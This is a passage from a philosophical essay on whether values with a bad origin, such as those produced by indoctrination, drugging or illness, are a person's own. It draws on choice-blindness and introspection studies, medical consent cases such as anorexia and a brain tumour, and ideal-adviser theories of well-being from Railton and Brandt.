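These correlations compare group averages, which can hide what each woman knew about her own ratings. Critics who reanalysed the data concluded that the women had some access to their own mental processes. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also accept that people are often right when the cause is obvious, as when someone dislikes a stranger who has just hit him.

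*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study doesn't discredit introspection, because sceptics mistake the causes of a decision for the process of deciding, and retrospection and reasoning for introspection. This may be a good defence of introspection, but it doesn't help anyone apply a historical condition. To apply one, Clara has to work out the causes of her value by retrospection and reasoning.

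### Changing one's mind without noticing

A study by Goethals and Reckman, which Nisbett and Wilson also describe, comes closer to values. High-school students gave their opinions on 30 social issues, including busing children to integrate schools. A week or two later, students who agreed about busing discussed it in groups of three. In each group, a fourth student, working for the experimenters, argued persistently against their view. Most of those who had supported busing came to oppose it.

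The experimenters then asked the students to recall their original opinions, and reminded them that the experimenters could check their answers. On average, the former supporters recalled that they had opposed busing all along. Students in a control group remembered their opinions accurately. No one reported that the discussion had changed their position.

These students had listened to arguments, so their new opinions might satisfy many historical conditions. But they could not have known this, because they didn't know their opinions had changed. Similarly, a person who believes she has always held a value has no reason to ask how she came to hold it.

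### Choice blindness

The stocking study shows that shoppers as a group were wrong about their reasons, but it doesn't identify which shoppers were wrong. A later method can show that a particular person's explanation is false. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

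People noticed the switch at the time in only 13 percent of 354 trials. Including trials in which they later claimed to have noticed something, the figure was no more than 26 percent. In the other trials, people usually explained a choice they had not made, and sounded as certain as when they explained their real choices. Some cited features that only the wrong face had. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen, so their original preference had left some trace. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice the switch "choice blindness". *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's research.

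In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) found a similar effect for moral opinions, which seem more important to people than a preference between two strangers' faces. They surveyed 160 people in a park and used a hidden paper slip to reverse the meaning of two statements after people had rated them, so that someone who had opposed government surveillance of e-mail now seemed to support it. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53 percent argued unequivocally for the opposite of an opinion they had just given.

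People were more likely to notice that a rating had been reversed when it was extreme, but they still missed almost a third of the reversals at the very ends of the scale. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing. Politically active people noticed more of the reversals on current issues, which suggests that involvement with a question makes people somewhat better at detecting them.

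During a Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, secretly altered people's answers on issues that divided the two main coalitions. People detected no more than 22 percent of the changes, and some changed how they intended to vote. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, used the same method in Argentina but found no change in voting intentions. Their participants were less confident about the altered answers, even when they didn't notice the alteration. Doubt may therefore be a weak sign that an answer has been altered, although it did not show in what people said in the experiment with faces.

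People also make the opposite mistake. In the experiments reported in *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), participants confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted if they had reached it by the wrong movement, and their later preferences changed. So a person's sense that a choice is not hers can be mistaken. This is a problem for Christman's later test, which relies on whether she feels alienated from a value.

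### Does the altered attitude last?

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) had 140 people rate 12 political proposals on a tablet and then go over four of their answers with an experimenter. Software had moved two of these answers to the other side of the scale. Half of the participants only confirmed their answers, while the others also explained them. The researchers questioned the participants again after a week, because a mistake that fades within minutes would tell us little about values.

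Participants corrected about half of the altered answers. A week later, attitudes were still shifted both among people who had explained the false answers and among those who had not, but the shift was considerably larger among those who had. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results. Inventing reasons for an opinion can apparently help produce it.

Other studies found weaker results. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) also studied preferences between faces. According to Strandberg and colleagues, it found a change immediately after the switch but none a week later. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made voters see themselves as more open to competing candidates, but claims only that the effect was at least momentary.

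Strandberg's participants were in a mild version of Ines's position until they were told the truth. The experimenters had deceived them about their own pasts, and some then held an attitude that the deception had helped to produce. On Colburn's account, the influence was covert if they could not have kept explaining the attitude in the same way after learning about the trick. Mele's condition is harder to apply, because they used their own reasoning to defend the false answer. They could not have applied either condition to themselves, because they didn't know about the trick.

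### Preferences that people form when asked

Sometimes a stated preference has no history to discover. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that on several issues, people who answered the same question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. Many apparently had no opinion but answered anyway. The psychologist Paul Slovic and others have argued that people often construct a preference when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, someone may choose one option over another but score the rejected option higher when rating each on a scale. People also choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90 percent survival rate than when told that it has a 10 percent death rate.

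The same problem affects the human ratings that developers use to train language models. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort these ratings into non-attitudes, constructed preferences, measurement errors and genuine preferences. They propose checking whether a person's answer stays the same over time and when the wording or order changes. In one dataset they examined, one rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

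These checks can show that a person has a stable attitude, but not how she acquired it. Ines would pass them as easily as Clara. A constructed preference can also express values that the person already has. Clara may never have considered whether she would join a community that forbids letters. If somebody asks her, her answer may depend on whether the question makes her think of silence or of her sister, but she already values both.

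### How far the evidence reaches

Most of these experiments concern small choices that people made seconds or minutes earlier. Clara has lived with her wish for years and has defended it many times, so she would surely notice if someone handed her a form saying she despised convents. Strandberg and colleagues cite a study in which people's party allegiances stayed the same for almost four decades. Choice blindness therefore gives little reason to think people are often mistaken about what their deepest values are.

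But people can know what they value without knowing why they came to value it, and the causes become harder to identify over time. Nisbett and Wilson expect explanations to become less accurate and more stereotyped as people forget what influenced them. If Clara says that silence drew her to the community, she may be repeating the usual explanation for such a vocation. Nisbett and Wilson accept, however, that people have a lot of private knowledge about their own pasts, their intentions and what they pay attention to. Clara can know that she read certain books and argued with her sister, even if she can't tell which of these experiences changed her.

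### Memory, diaries and other people

Memory is a poor check on an invented account because the account can alter the memory. Strandberg and colleagues cite earlier choice-blindness research in which accepting false feedback about a choice affected people's later memories of it. A false memory can also create a preference. *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences* describes an experiment in which researchers falsely suggested to 180 people that egg salad had made them ill as children. A significant minority came to believe it, and the belief affected what they ate up to four months later.

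A diary is better evidence than memory of when a value arose. Goethals and Reckman could show that the students had misremembered their opinions only because they had recorded those opinions before the discussion. Clara's diary could likewise show that she once found silence oppressive, and that she considered her sister's objections before she changed her mind. It is less reliable evidence of why she changed, because her explanations at the time may have been as mistaken as the shoppers' explanations about the stockings.

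Other people are no better than Ines at seeing causes inside her mind, but they may know about events that she has forgotten or never noticed. Her neighbours may have seen the lights on all night during her four months with the group. Her friends may still have the letters that her captors returned unopened. Such evidence could show that some of her memories are false, which nothing in her own mind could do. Outsiders, including doctors, can also be biased about what they saw.

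It is hardest to know what a person would have valued otherwise. The experimenters measured the effect of the word pairs by comparing students who had memorised them with students who had not. Suppose that 20 out of 100 students in the first group say "Tide", and 10 out of 100 in the second. If memorising the pair never stopped anyone from saying "Tide", about half of those 20 would have said it anyway. But the comparison can't show which half a particular student belongs to. Similarly, even if most of the group's recruits would never otherwise have wanted an enclosed life, Ines might have wanted one anyway.

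### When the account may be invented

Suppose Clara has always said that a nun's memoir convinced her to join the community. She then learns from her diary that she had decided to join a month before she opened the memoir. Her explanation of her wish to join was false, and she doesn't yet have another, but it doesn't follow that the wish had a bad origin.

Whether she should also doubt the wish depends on how she used the account. If she took the memoir's arguments as reasons for a life of prayer, she can still ask whether they are good ones, since an argument can support a value it did not cause. She should be careful, though, because repeating those arguments for years may have strengthened the wish, much as explaining a false answer strengthened participants' support for it in Strandberg's experiments. If she trusted the wish because she thought it had survived a long period of doubt before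 she read the memoir, and the diary shows no such period, she has lost a reason to trust it.

How worried she should be about her history depends on what a historical condition rules out. Neither she nor anyone else can be confident of meeting a condition that rules out every influence they didn't notice. But she can be fairly confident of meeting one that rules out only drastic interference, such as four months without proper sleep. Such treatment is rare and usually has witnesses, so she can believe that nothing like it happened to her without knowing exactly what caused her wish. Ines could reason the same way and would be wrong, but she could find out only from someone who knew what had happened to her.

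## Judging the authenticity of patients' wishes

Doctors usually know even less than their patients about how the patients' wishes arose, but they may still have to decide whether to act on a wish that seems foreign to the person who has it.

### A dancer who refuses surgery

Ahlin's example is Anna, the ballet dancer who risks losing her leg because she refuses a minor operation. She moved across the country to attend the best ballet schools and gave up relationships that got in the way of her career. Her doctor thinks the refusal is out of character and wonders whether it is really Anna's.

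The usual rules of informed consent still require the doctor to let Anna refuse. A patient's consent or refusal is valid if she is informed, competent and acting voluntarily. Anna has the information, and nobody has put pressure on her. Doctors can check competence with a standard interview called the MacCAT-T, which Ahlin Marceta says takes 15 to 20 minutes. The interviewer asks the patient to put the medical information in her own words, to say whether it applies to her, and to state and explain her choice. Anna can do all of this. The interview does not require her choice to fit with what she wanted before.

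If the rules also required authenticity, the doctor could declare Anna's refusal invalid and operate against her will, claiming to serve her true wishes. A doctor who misjudged those wishes would be forcing surgery on a woman who had the right to refuse it.

### The argument from testability

In a 2014 paper on psychiatric care, Manne Sjöstrand and Niklas Juth asked which patients are inauthentic enough to lose rights that other patients have, and how anyone could test for this. On the theory they preferred, whether a desire is authentic depends on the patient's own attitude to it once she knows where it came from. But they noted that people often can't fully explain why they have a desire, and that checking whether their explanations are correct is even harder. They concluded that authenticity is a highly problematic criterion.

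Sjöstrand and Juth examined theories one at a time. Ahlin instead argues that whole families of theories fail, and he extends the conclusion to all of health care. His argument from testability has three premises:

1. Doctors may use authenticity as a criterion for valid consent only if they can reliably detect it in other people.
2. Theories of authenticity rely on the person's endorsement of a desire, the desire's origin, or its coherence with her other desires.
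3. Doctors cannot reliably detect any of these.

On the endorsement theories Ahlin considers, Anna's refusal is authentic if she would endorse her desire knowing exactly why she has it. If this full knowledge is only hypothetical, he says, nobody can observe what she would do with it. If she could actually have it, observers would have to confirm that she did and that her endorsement was genuine, which would require brain-imaging technology that does not exist.

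Ahlin is too quick to dismiss hypothetical endorsement. People often have good evidence for hypothetical claims, such as the claim that a vase would break if someone dropped it. If the doctor suspects that Anna is refusing because her aunt died under anaesthetic, the doctor can say so and see how Anna responds. If Anna is startled and asks about the risks, that is some evidence that she would not endorse her refusal if she fully understood its cause. Such evidence would be much weaker for Ines, because her captors also shaped how she would respond.

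Ahlin accepts that the origin of a desire can be traced in theory. In practice, someone would have to find out when Anna's desire formed and whether she was in control of the process. That would probably take deep psychological analysis, a detailed biography and interviews with people who were close to her at the time. It would also require Anna's consent, which she might also refuse.

This objection is convincing against any condition that requires a person to have controlled how her desire formed, but less so against one that rules out only drastic interference. A doctor who learned about Ines's four months would have grounds for concern without knowing the rest of her life story.

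To apply a coherence theory, the doctor would need a complete list of Anna's desires, including ones she will have only in future situations. A shorter list would require a decision about which desires matter. Even with a complete list, the doctor would know only that the refusal clashes with Anna's devotion to dancing, and the devotion might be the inauthentic one. Ahlin gives the example of a woman who surprises everyone close to her by revealing that she is gay. Her attraction to women does not fit her earlier behaviour, but it would be absurd to call it inauthentic for that reason. He concludes that observers cannot discover which of two clashing desires to discard and have to make a value judgement.

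A coherence theorist could avoid judging which desire is better by always favouring the more enduring one. But this rule can give the wrong answer in the example of the gay woman, whose earlier relationships with men may have lasted for years because she feared her family's reaction.

### Does a reliable test have to be a certain one?

Ahlin lists several limits to his argument. Some theories may belong to none of his three families. He leaves out substantive theories, and he assumes that one can study authentic desires without first saying what an authentic person is. Someone might also build a theory of authenticity around what doctors can detect. He allows that a surprising refusal may oblige a doctor to check the patient's competence again, explain the facts differently or ask a colleague to confirm them.

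In his 2019 thesis, Ahlin Marceta called his own claim that doctors cannot reliably detect authenticity "an overstatement". He still held that detecting it is difficult, and was ambivalent about whether consent should require authenticity.

This was a sensible retreat, because medical tests can be reliable without being certain. How reliable a test must be depends on what doctors do with the result. Suppose 20 of 1,000 competent refusals rest on inauthentic desires, and an assessment flags 80 percent of those 20 but also 10 percent of the other 980. It will flag 16 inauthentic refusals and 98 authentic ones. If doctors override every flagged refusal, they will wrongly force treatment on about six patients for each inauthentic refusal they catch. If they only arrange another conversation, each of the 98 wrongly flagged patients loses an hour.

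These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to get, because measuring an assessment's error rate requires an independent way of knowing which refusals are authentic. This problem gives us a stronger version of the argument from testability, because it explains why experience alone might not make doctors better at the task. The argument counts heavily against using such an assessment to override refusals, but hardly at all against using one to decide which patients to talk to again.

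### Authenticity as a protection for patients

In *The Need for Authenticity-Based Autonomy in Medical Ethics*, White (2017) argues that medicine needs the concept of authenticity to protect patients whose doctors disagree with them. Doctors seldom question the competence of a patient who accepts their advice, but they may take a refusal as proof that the patient has not understood.

Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp rejected an authenticity requirement as too demanding, since people often make perfectly good choices that are out of character, and everyday choices, such as which washing powder to buy, don't need to express a person's deepest values. White agrees about everyday choices. For high-stakes ones, she would use a patient's enduring values as a frame of reference when assessing whether the patient understands her situation, rather than as an additional requirement.

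She illustrates this with two beliefs that a doctor might dispute. One patient believes he will burn in hell if he accepts a blood transfusion. Another knows that half of the patients with his condition die in surgery, but is sure he will survive because he is a fighter. White thinks doctors should not assess the first belief, because it is part of a religion around which the patient has built his life. She thinks they should challenge the second, because it is a mistake about probability that could prevent the patient from getting what he wants, which is to live.

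White also finds a practical test in Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum, who developed the MacCAT-T. When a patient refuses treatment on religious grounds, they suggest checking whether her beliefs predate the treatment decision and whether she has acted on them before. A doctor can often learn this from her family or records. The test doesn't require anyone to know what caused the beliefs, so it avoids most of Ahlin's objections.

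The test is better at supporting a patient's wishes than at screening out inauthentic ones. If a patient has refused transfusions for 20 years, her doctor has good reason to accept that she means it. But someone who converted last month may be just as sincere, and Anna may have changed her mind about dancing, so failing the test is weak evidence that a refusal is inauthentic. A wish with a bad origin can also pass, since Ines's wish will be an enduring value if she stays in the community long enough.

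### The man with a brain tumour

Doctors sometimes find out what caused a desire. In 2003, Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow published the case of a 40-year-old man who suddenly developed a sexual interest in children. Ahlin Marceta (2020) recounts in *Resolved and unresolved bioethical authenticity problems* that the man had no history of such desires, did not want them, and joined a 12-step programme for sexual addiction. Doctors then found a tumour in the right orbitofrontal part of his brain. The desires disappeared after surgeons removed the tumour. When the desires returned, doctors found that the tumour had grown back.

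The man's desires came and went with the tumour. This is close to an experiment, and it is much better evidence of a cause than any account he could have given by looking back. But it does not show that history matters to authenticity. He rejected the desires, so Frankfurt's theory also implies that they were not his own. Frankfurt's theory and historical theories would disagree only if the tumour had also made him welcome the desires.

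The case helped to shape a more practical account, which Ahlin Marceta (2018), in *A non-ideal authenticity-based conceptualization of personal autonomy*, offers as a guide to when one person may judge another's desire inauthentic. He starts from the idea that a desire is inauthentic if the person would disapprove of it on informed reflection. Two factors together are evidence that she would:

- Deviation: the desire does not fit with how her identity has developed and how she maintains it now.
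- Alien causes: the desire comes from something that is not normal to her physical or mental make-up.

How far a wish deviates from a patient's other wishes and how alien its cause is are both matters of degree. If Anna wants a beer the night before a show, her wish deviates too little from her others to matter. Her refusal of surgery deviates a great deal, but nobody knows what caused it, so the doctor is not justified in calling it inauthentic. An alien cause is not enough either. If a tumour gave a lifelong sugar addict a craving for sweets, the craving would still be typical of him.

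Ahlin Marceta limits the account to people whose medical condition may lead them to hurt themselves or others. He does this because of a case described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks, in which a shy 90-year-old woman began to joke and flirt with young men. The cause was untreated syphilis, so both factors were present. But she enjoyed her new self and wanted to keep it, and it seems wrong to call her desires inauthentic.

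The restriction to harmful cases does not explain this verdict, though it may be reasonable as a rule about when to intervene. A simpler explanation is that the two factors are only evidence that a person would disapprove of her desire, and this woman approved of hers. If the syphilis had also produced her approval, that approval would count for less, and the harmlessness of her flirting would not make it any more her own.

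Ahlin Marceta (2020) concedes that the account helps with only three of nine types of case. One of the six it leaves unsolved is indoctrination. Another is the case of Tess, a patient who felt truly herself for the first time on the antidepressant Prozac. Some months after she stopped taking it, she told her psychiatrist, "I'm not myself". A drug seems as alien a cause as a tumour, but Tess identified with its effects.

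### What patients with anorexia want

In anorexia nervosa, it is much less clear which desires come from the illness. Jacinta Tan and colleagues interviewed ten girls and young women with the disorder, aged 13 to 21, along with eight sets of parents. Some patients could understand and reason about their treatment well enough to pass the usual tests of competence, but their values had changed. One said that she "wasn't really bothered about dying, as long as I died thin". Some also considered the disorder part of themselves and thought they would not be the same people if they recovered.

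Tan and colleagues called values that come from the disorder "pathological values", and argued that decisions based on them are not authentic. Hermann, Trachsel and colleagues (2016) explain in *Emotion and Value in the Evaluation of Medical Decision-Making Capacity* that the patient's extreme concern with thinness tends to disappear when the disorder does. This resembles the evidence about the tumour but is weaker. The diagnosis of anorexia already includes an intense fear of fatness, so it is not surprising that the fear and the disorder disappear together. Surgeons, by contrast, could identify the tumour independently of the man's desires.

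Grisso and Appelbaum replied that many of the patients had ordinary problems with competence. Some had said that the risk of death did not apply to them. A doctor can question a refusal that rests on such a belief without calling the patient's values inauthentic. White finds this plausible for some patients but not all. If a patient accepts that she may die and has valued thinness above everything else for years, White's own standard protects her refusal.

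### Desires that take over

A further difficulty is that the desire to lose weight may have begun harmlessly. Gough (2025), in *Affect, Autonomy, Authenticity, and the Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity*, describes people who freely decide to lose weight before they have any disorder. The desire then grows until it dominates everything else. The person revises any belief or desire that conflicts with it, and in extreme cases she gives up her wish to live. Her desire to lose weight has an innocent origin, and she endorses it. It also fits with her other attitudes, but only because she has reshaped them around it. Gough calls this "tyrannical coherence".

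Gough proposes an extra condition, non-tyranny, under which a person makes a decision autonomously only if she can resist the influence of any single desire, emotion or value on it. She may lose this ability because a desire no longer responds to her other attitudes and either pushes her to act with exhausting force or distorts the rest of her thinking. A sudden urge can also move her before she has a chance to reject it. Being unable to resist a value is different from refusing to. Gough, for example, is a committed vegan who never expects to eat meat but could decide to.

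Non-tyranny is a non-historical condition, so a doctor could apply it without investigating a patient's past. But it would not separate Ines from Clara, and Gough thinks that Beth, the brainwashed philosopher, meets it because her new values interact harmoniously. The condition is also very demanding. Gough denies that anyone should stop parents who cannot help rushing to save their child, but accepts that these parents are not acting autonomously. That is hard to reconcile with the natural view that a devoted parent governs herself.

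Gough assumes that doctors should not simply respect these refusals. Jonathan Pugh, who defends a coherence theory, leans towards respecting them. Someone who agrees with Pugh can say that the patient's value is terrible but still her own. Gough's best reply is that the patient's other attitudes can no longer correct this value, which is a fault in how she makes decisions, regardless of what she values.

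The law in England and Wales does not clearly recognise this fault. Under the Mental Capacity Act, a person can make a decision if she can understand, retain and use the relevant information and communicate her choice. The official guidance adds that she may be unable to do this if some consideration is too strong for her to ignore. Pugh objects that sensible people also find some considerations too strong to ignore. A woman with mild headaches who learns that an operation has a 90 percent chance of killing her can't ignore that fact, but she is competent to refuse the operation.

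Gough admits it is hard to tell whether a patient could resist a desire, especially if she has a reason to lie about it. But he points out that psychologists have validated measures of how well people regulate their emotions. These would give only partial evidence about a particular decision, as general tests of memory and reasoning do now. So Ahlin's argument counts no more against non-tyranny than against some abilities that doctors already assess.

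### Observers and the "true self"

Doctors may call a wish inauthentic because they think it is bad. *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), by George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe, reports experiments on how people make such judgements. In the first, participants were more likely to see a person's true self in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad. The second repeated this finding and showed that the participants' own moral values influenced their answers. In the third, the same tendency appeared whether feelings or beliefs were responsible for the behaviour, which counts against the explanation that people simply think one of these reveals the true self better than the other.

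These experiments give doctors a reason to distrust an impression that a refusal is not what the patient really wants, though trained doctors may judge more carefully than the participants did. The experiments do not show that there is no fact about which values are a person's own. In the 2008 survey *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa*, 72 percent of respondents agreed that when patients with anorexia refuse treatment, the refusal does not fully reflect their true wishes or personality. The psychiatrists may have learned this from patients who recovered and were grateful, or they may have assumed that a patient's true self shares their own values, or both.

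Gough reports signs of bias in decisions about capacity. English clinicians and judges tend to find that anorexia removes a person's capacity but that alcohol dependence does not. People with emotionally unstable personality disorder say that hospitals have turned them away when they asked for help with suicidal urges, on the grounds that they had the capacity to decide whether to die.

One proposed safeguard is to assess how a patient values things and ignore what she values. *The ability to value* (2024) recommends adding this ability to the tests of capacity. Many patients with anorexia want both to be thin and to live, and an assessor could ask how a patient deals with this conflict without deciding which wish is correct. This approach fits well with Gough's concern about desires that take over, though an assessor who dislikes the outcome may still find fault with how the patient reached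 it.

### Who should have to prove what?

Ahlin Marceta presumes that a generally competent person acts on authentic desires unless there is reason to think otherwise, much as Quante presumes that adults are autonomous. If patients instead had to prove that their wishes are their own, few could, because people know little about the causes of their own values. Those who had to provide proof would also mostly be patients who disagree with their doctors, since nobody asks patients who agree for it.

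Whoever wants to override a refusal should therefore bear the burden of proof, and showing that the refusal is surprising or unwise should not be enough to meet it. They should have evidence of a fault independent of the patient's choice, such as a tumour, a false belief about her illness or a record of drastic interference.

A psychiatric diagnosis alone does not meet this burden. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* cites a study by Elzakkers and colleagues of 70 women with anorexia, 46 of whom clinicians judged to have full mental capacity. The MacCAT-T gave a similar figure, 43. Yet Boyle, cited by Gough, says there is no recorded case in which a court found that a patient with anorexia had the capacity to refuse treatment. Courts may see the most severe cases, which could explain part of the difference. But *A lived experience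 response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* describes a worse explanation, that some assessors presume incapacity from the anorexia itself. Doctors also disagree with one another. In Takimoto's (2022) survey of physicians who treat eating disorders, reported in *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, 23 percent in Japan, 32 percent in the United Kingdom and 35 percent in the United States said that such patients lack the capacity to make appropriate decisions.

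The presumption should protect patients from unwanted treatment, and hospitals should not use it to turn away someone who asks for help. A man who goes to a hospital because he is afraid of his suicidal urges has already shown which of his desires he wants to resist. The hospital can help him without deciding which desire is authentic.

Anna is asking her doctor only to leave her alone. The doctor can ask for her reasons, explain again that she risks amputation, bring in a colleague and, if her leg can safely wait, offer her time to reconsider. If Anna still refuses, and nobody finds anything wrong with her decision except that it is surprising, the doctor should not operate. Under this policy, a patient will sometimes lose her leg because of a desire that was not really her own, but the opposite policy would let doctors operate on competent people whenever their choices seemed sufficiently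 out of character.

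## Ideal-adviser accounts and values with a bad origin

Anna's doctor may never learn where her refusal came from, but can still ask what she would want if she fully understood her situation. Several philosophers have based accounts of a person's good on a question like this. These philosophers correct a person's wishes by imagining her better informed, without requiring that she acquired those wishes in any particular way.

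Ideal-adviser accounts start from the fact that people often want the wrong things. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that the marriage would fail. People can also fail to want what would benefit them. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, although he would love it if he tried it. Better information would correct both people's desires.

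### Four ways to improve a person

In a post on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author trace the idea back to at least 1874, when Henry Sidgwick considered it. The table lists his formulation and three later ones.

| Philosopher | What the improved person has | Which of her wishes determine her good |
|---|---|---|
| Sidgwick, 1874 | Accurate foresight of the consequences of every action open to her | What she would now desire |
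| Brandt, 1979 | Repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts and to logic | The desires that would survive this exposure or arise from it |
| Harsanyi, 1982 | All the relevant facts, the greatest possible care in reasoning and a state of mind suited to rational choice | The preferences she would have |
| Railton, 1986 | Complete and vivid knowledge of herself and her surroundings, and faultless reasoning about means to her ends | What she would want herself to want if she were in her actual position |

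John Harsanyi started from a person's own wishes because of a principle he called preference autonomy. As *Desire-fulfillment theory* quotes it, the ultimate criterion of what is good for someone "can only be his own wants and his own preferences". Richard Brandt proposed a reform of language in which philosophers would discuss what people rationally desire instead of what is good.

Only Peter Railton's version has an adviser in the strict sense, because only he asks what the improved person would want for the actual person.

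### Lonnie and the glass of milk

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, defines what is good *for* someone, which may differ from what is morally good. He imagines A+, a version of an actual person, A, with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and knowledge of every fact about A's body, mind, history and circumstances. He asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual condition. A thing is good for A if and only if it would satisfy an interest that A+ would identify in this way.

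Lonnie is miserable while travelling abroad. He craves a tall glass of milk, which is familiar and, he hopes, will settle his stomach. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, which people often can't tell from how they feel. He also knows that milk is hard to digest and would make the dehydration worse, while plenty of clear fluids would soon make Lonnie feel better and even ease his homesickness. Taking into account how unpleasant Lonnie would find the clear fluids, Lonnie-Plus would still want Lonnie to want them, so they are what is good for Lonnie, rather than the milk.

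Railton compares Lonnie with Tad, another dehydrated traveller, who wants clear fluids, drinks them and recovers. Tad may know the standard treatment, or he may want the right drink by luck. Either way, his want matches his interests, so its origin doesn't affect whether the fluids are good for him.

Asking what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself would be simpler, but he and Lonnie have different needs. For example, crazy88 and the co-author describe someone who wants to see a film and should look up when it starts. Her fully informed self already knows, so she has no desire to look it up. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines an uneducated labourer whose ideal self has learned mathematics and loves proving complicated theorems. That love has little bearing on what kind of life would be good for the labourer.

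An account that asks the ideal self for advice needs a standard for how he adapts his wishes to his actual self's situation. Shemmer points out that an ideal self who wanted leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self might just have a perverse desire to see his actual self suffer. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would be circular, because benevolence is a concern for someone's well-being, which the account is supposed to define. Railton can reply that the adviser imagines being in the actual person's position, so he would be choosing the hard work for himself. But Railton also admits that the ideal self, A+, may be psychologically unable to set aside the desires he has as A+. He compares this to measuring instruments that disturb what they measure, and thinks it calls for caution in judging people's interests.

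### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Brandt's procedure is easier to imagine carrying out. In what he calls cognitive psychotherapy, a person confronts a desire with relevant information, which she calls to mind repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Suppose a dog bit a woman when she was four, and she has disliked all dogs ever since. Whenever she meets one, she calls to mind how rarely dogs bite and what this one is like. Brandt counts her aversion as irrational if enough of this treatment would make it fade, and as rational otherwise.

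Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that the test is for desires for a thing's own sake. Brandt excludes from his procedure evaluative language, reward and punishment, the influence of anyone's prestige, and artificially induced states such as relaxation. These exclusions matter because repetition can also indoctrinate people, as it did Ines. Her captors relied on exhaustion and the claim that prayer is the most important work, and Brandt's procedure allows neither.

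Brandt thought that some desires, because of how they arose, would fade if the person fully considered the relevant facts. A man who grew up poor, for example, may have an exaggerated desire for wealth. But the desire is irrational only if it would fade, and his upbringing is only a reason to expect that it would. He may well respond to the facts about his childhood with pride in how far he has come, and want wealth as much as before.

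Brandt accepted that a desire learned firmly enough at an early age may resist any amount of exposure, and he wrote that such desires "qualify as rational" by his definition. Sennett considers this a serious mistake. It implies that a compulsive eater's desire for food is rational if vivid awareness of the danger doesn't weaken it. He suggests we might call a desire rational only if the facts would create or strengthen it, irrational if they would alter it, and non-rational if they would have no effect. The compulsion would then not count as rational, but this wouldn't help with Ines, because the facts might strengthen her wish or have no effect on it, and the same is true of Clara's.

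Brandt also limits which facts count. According to Velleman's *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), a person may draw only on the science of her day, logic, and factual claims that publicly accessible evidence supports. If nobody has evidence of Ines's four months with the group, she will never face them in Brandt's procedure, but Railton's adviser would still know about them.

### What the ideal self inherits

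Full information removes the effects of a bad origin when those effects depend on a false belief. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb 1995) gives the example of a thirsty man who would stop wanting to drink from a glass if he learned that it held poison. Similarly, Ines may want nothing more to do with her old friends because she thinks they stopped writing to her. Her ideal self would know that her captors returned her friends' letters, and would probably want her to see those friends again.

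Other implanted values don't depend on a false belief. Nadia, whose employer drugged her, knows the truth about gardening and the drug, and still loves gardening. Railton's formula probably implies that gardening is good for her, which seems right. But suppose the drug had instead made her devoted to the nursery where she works. She wants it to thrive for its own sake, so she works there unpaid every evening. She still likes her friends, but she no longer has time to see them.

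Let the numbers below stand for how much she wants each way of spending an evening.

| | At the nursery | With friends |
|---|---|---|
| Before the drug | 2 | 6 |
| After the drug | 8 | 6 |
| After the drug, knowing how tired the work will make her | 7 | 6 |

Nadia-Plus has the third set of wants if nothing else she learns makes a difference. Her reasoning is faultless, but in Railton's account it concerns only how to achieve her ends, so it gives her no reason to reject an end. She would want Nadia to keep wanting to work at the nursery. The formula therefore implies that the unpaid evenings are good for Nadia. Nadia-Plus might even want Nadia to avoid a friend who is trying to talk her out of those evenings.

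Learning about the drug could change this result. Railton's adviser knows the person's history, so two people with identical minds but different pasts could receive different advice, just as they could get different results from Christman's later test. If Nadia hates being used, the discovery might lower the 7 to 5, and Nadia-Plus would then want her to see her friends. But a discovery like this can weaken an implanted value only if the person still has other values that give her reason to reject it. If the drug also made Nadia proud that her employer chose her, the discovery might raise the 7 instead. Ines would thank God for the four months. Beth's brainwashers erased every value that competed with philosophy, and learning this wouldn't bring those values back.

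Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, asks whether an ideal-adviser account relies on a person's present tastes or on the tastes she would have if idealized. In Zhuang's example, David might love music if fully informed but may have no feeling for it now. Which tastes the account uses matters for David but not for Nadia, because she and her ideal self are both devoted to the nursery.

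### Two possible repairs

One repair is to add a historical condition, so that the ideal self starts only from values the person acquired properly. We would remove Nadia's devotion before giving her any information. Nadia-Plus would then rate an evening at the nursery at 2 or less, and might want Nadia to spend her evenings with friends.

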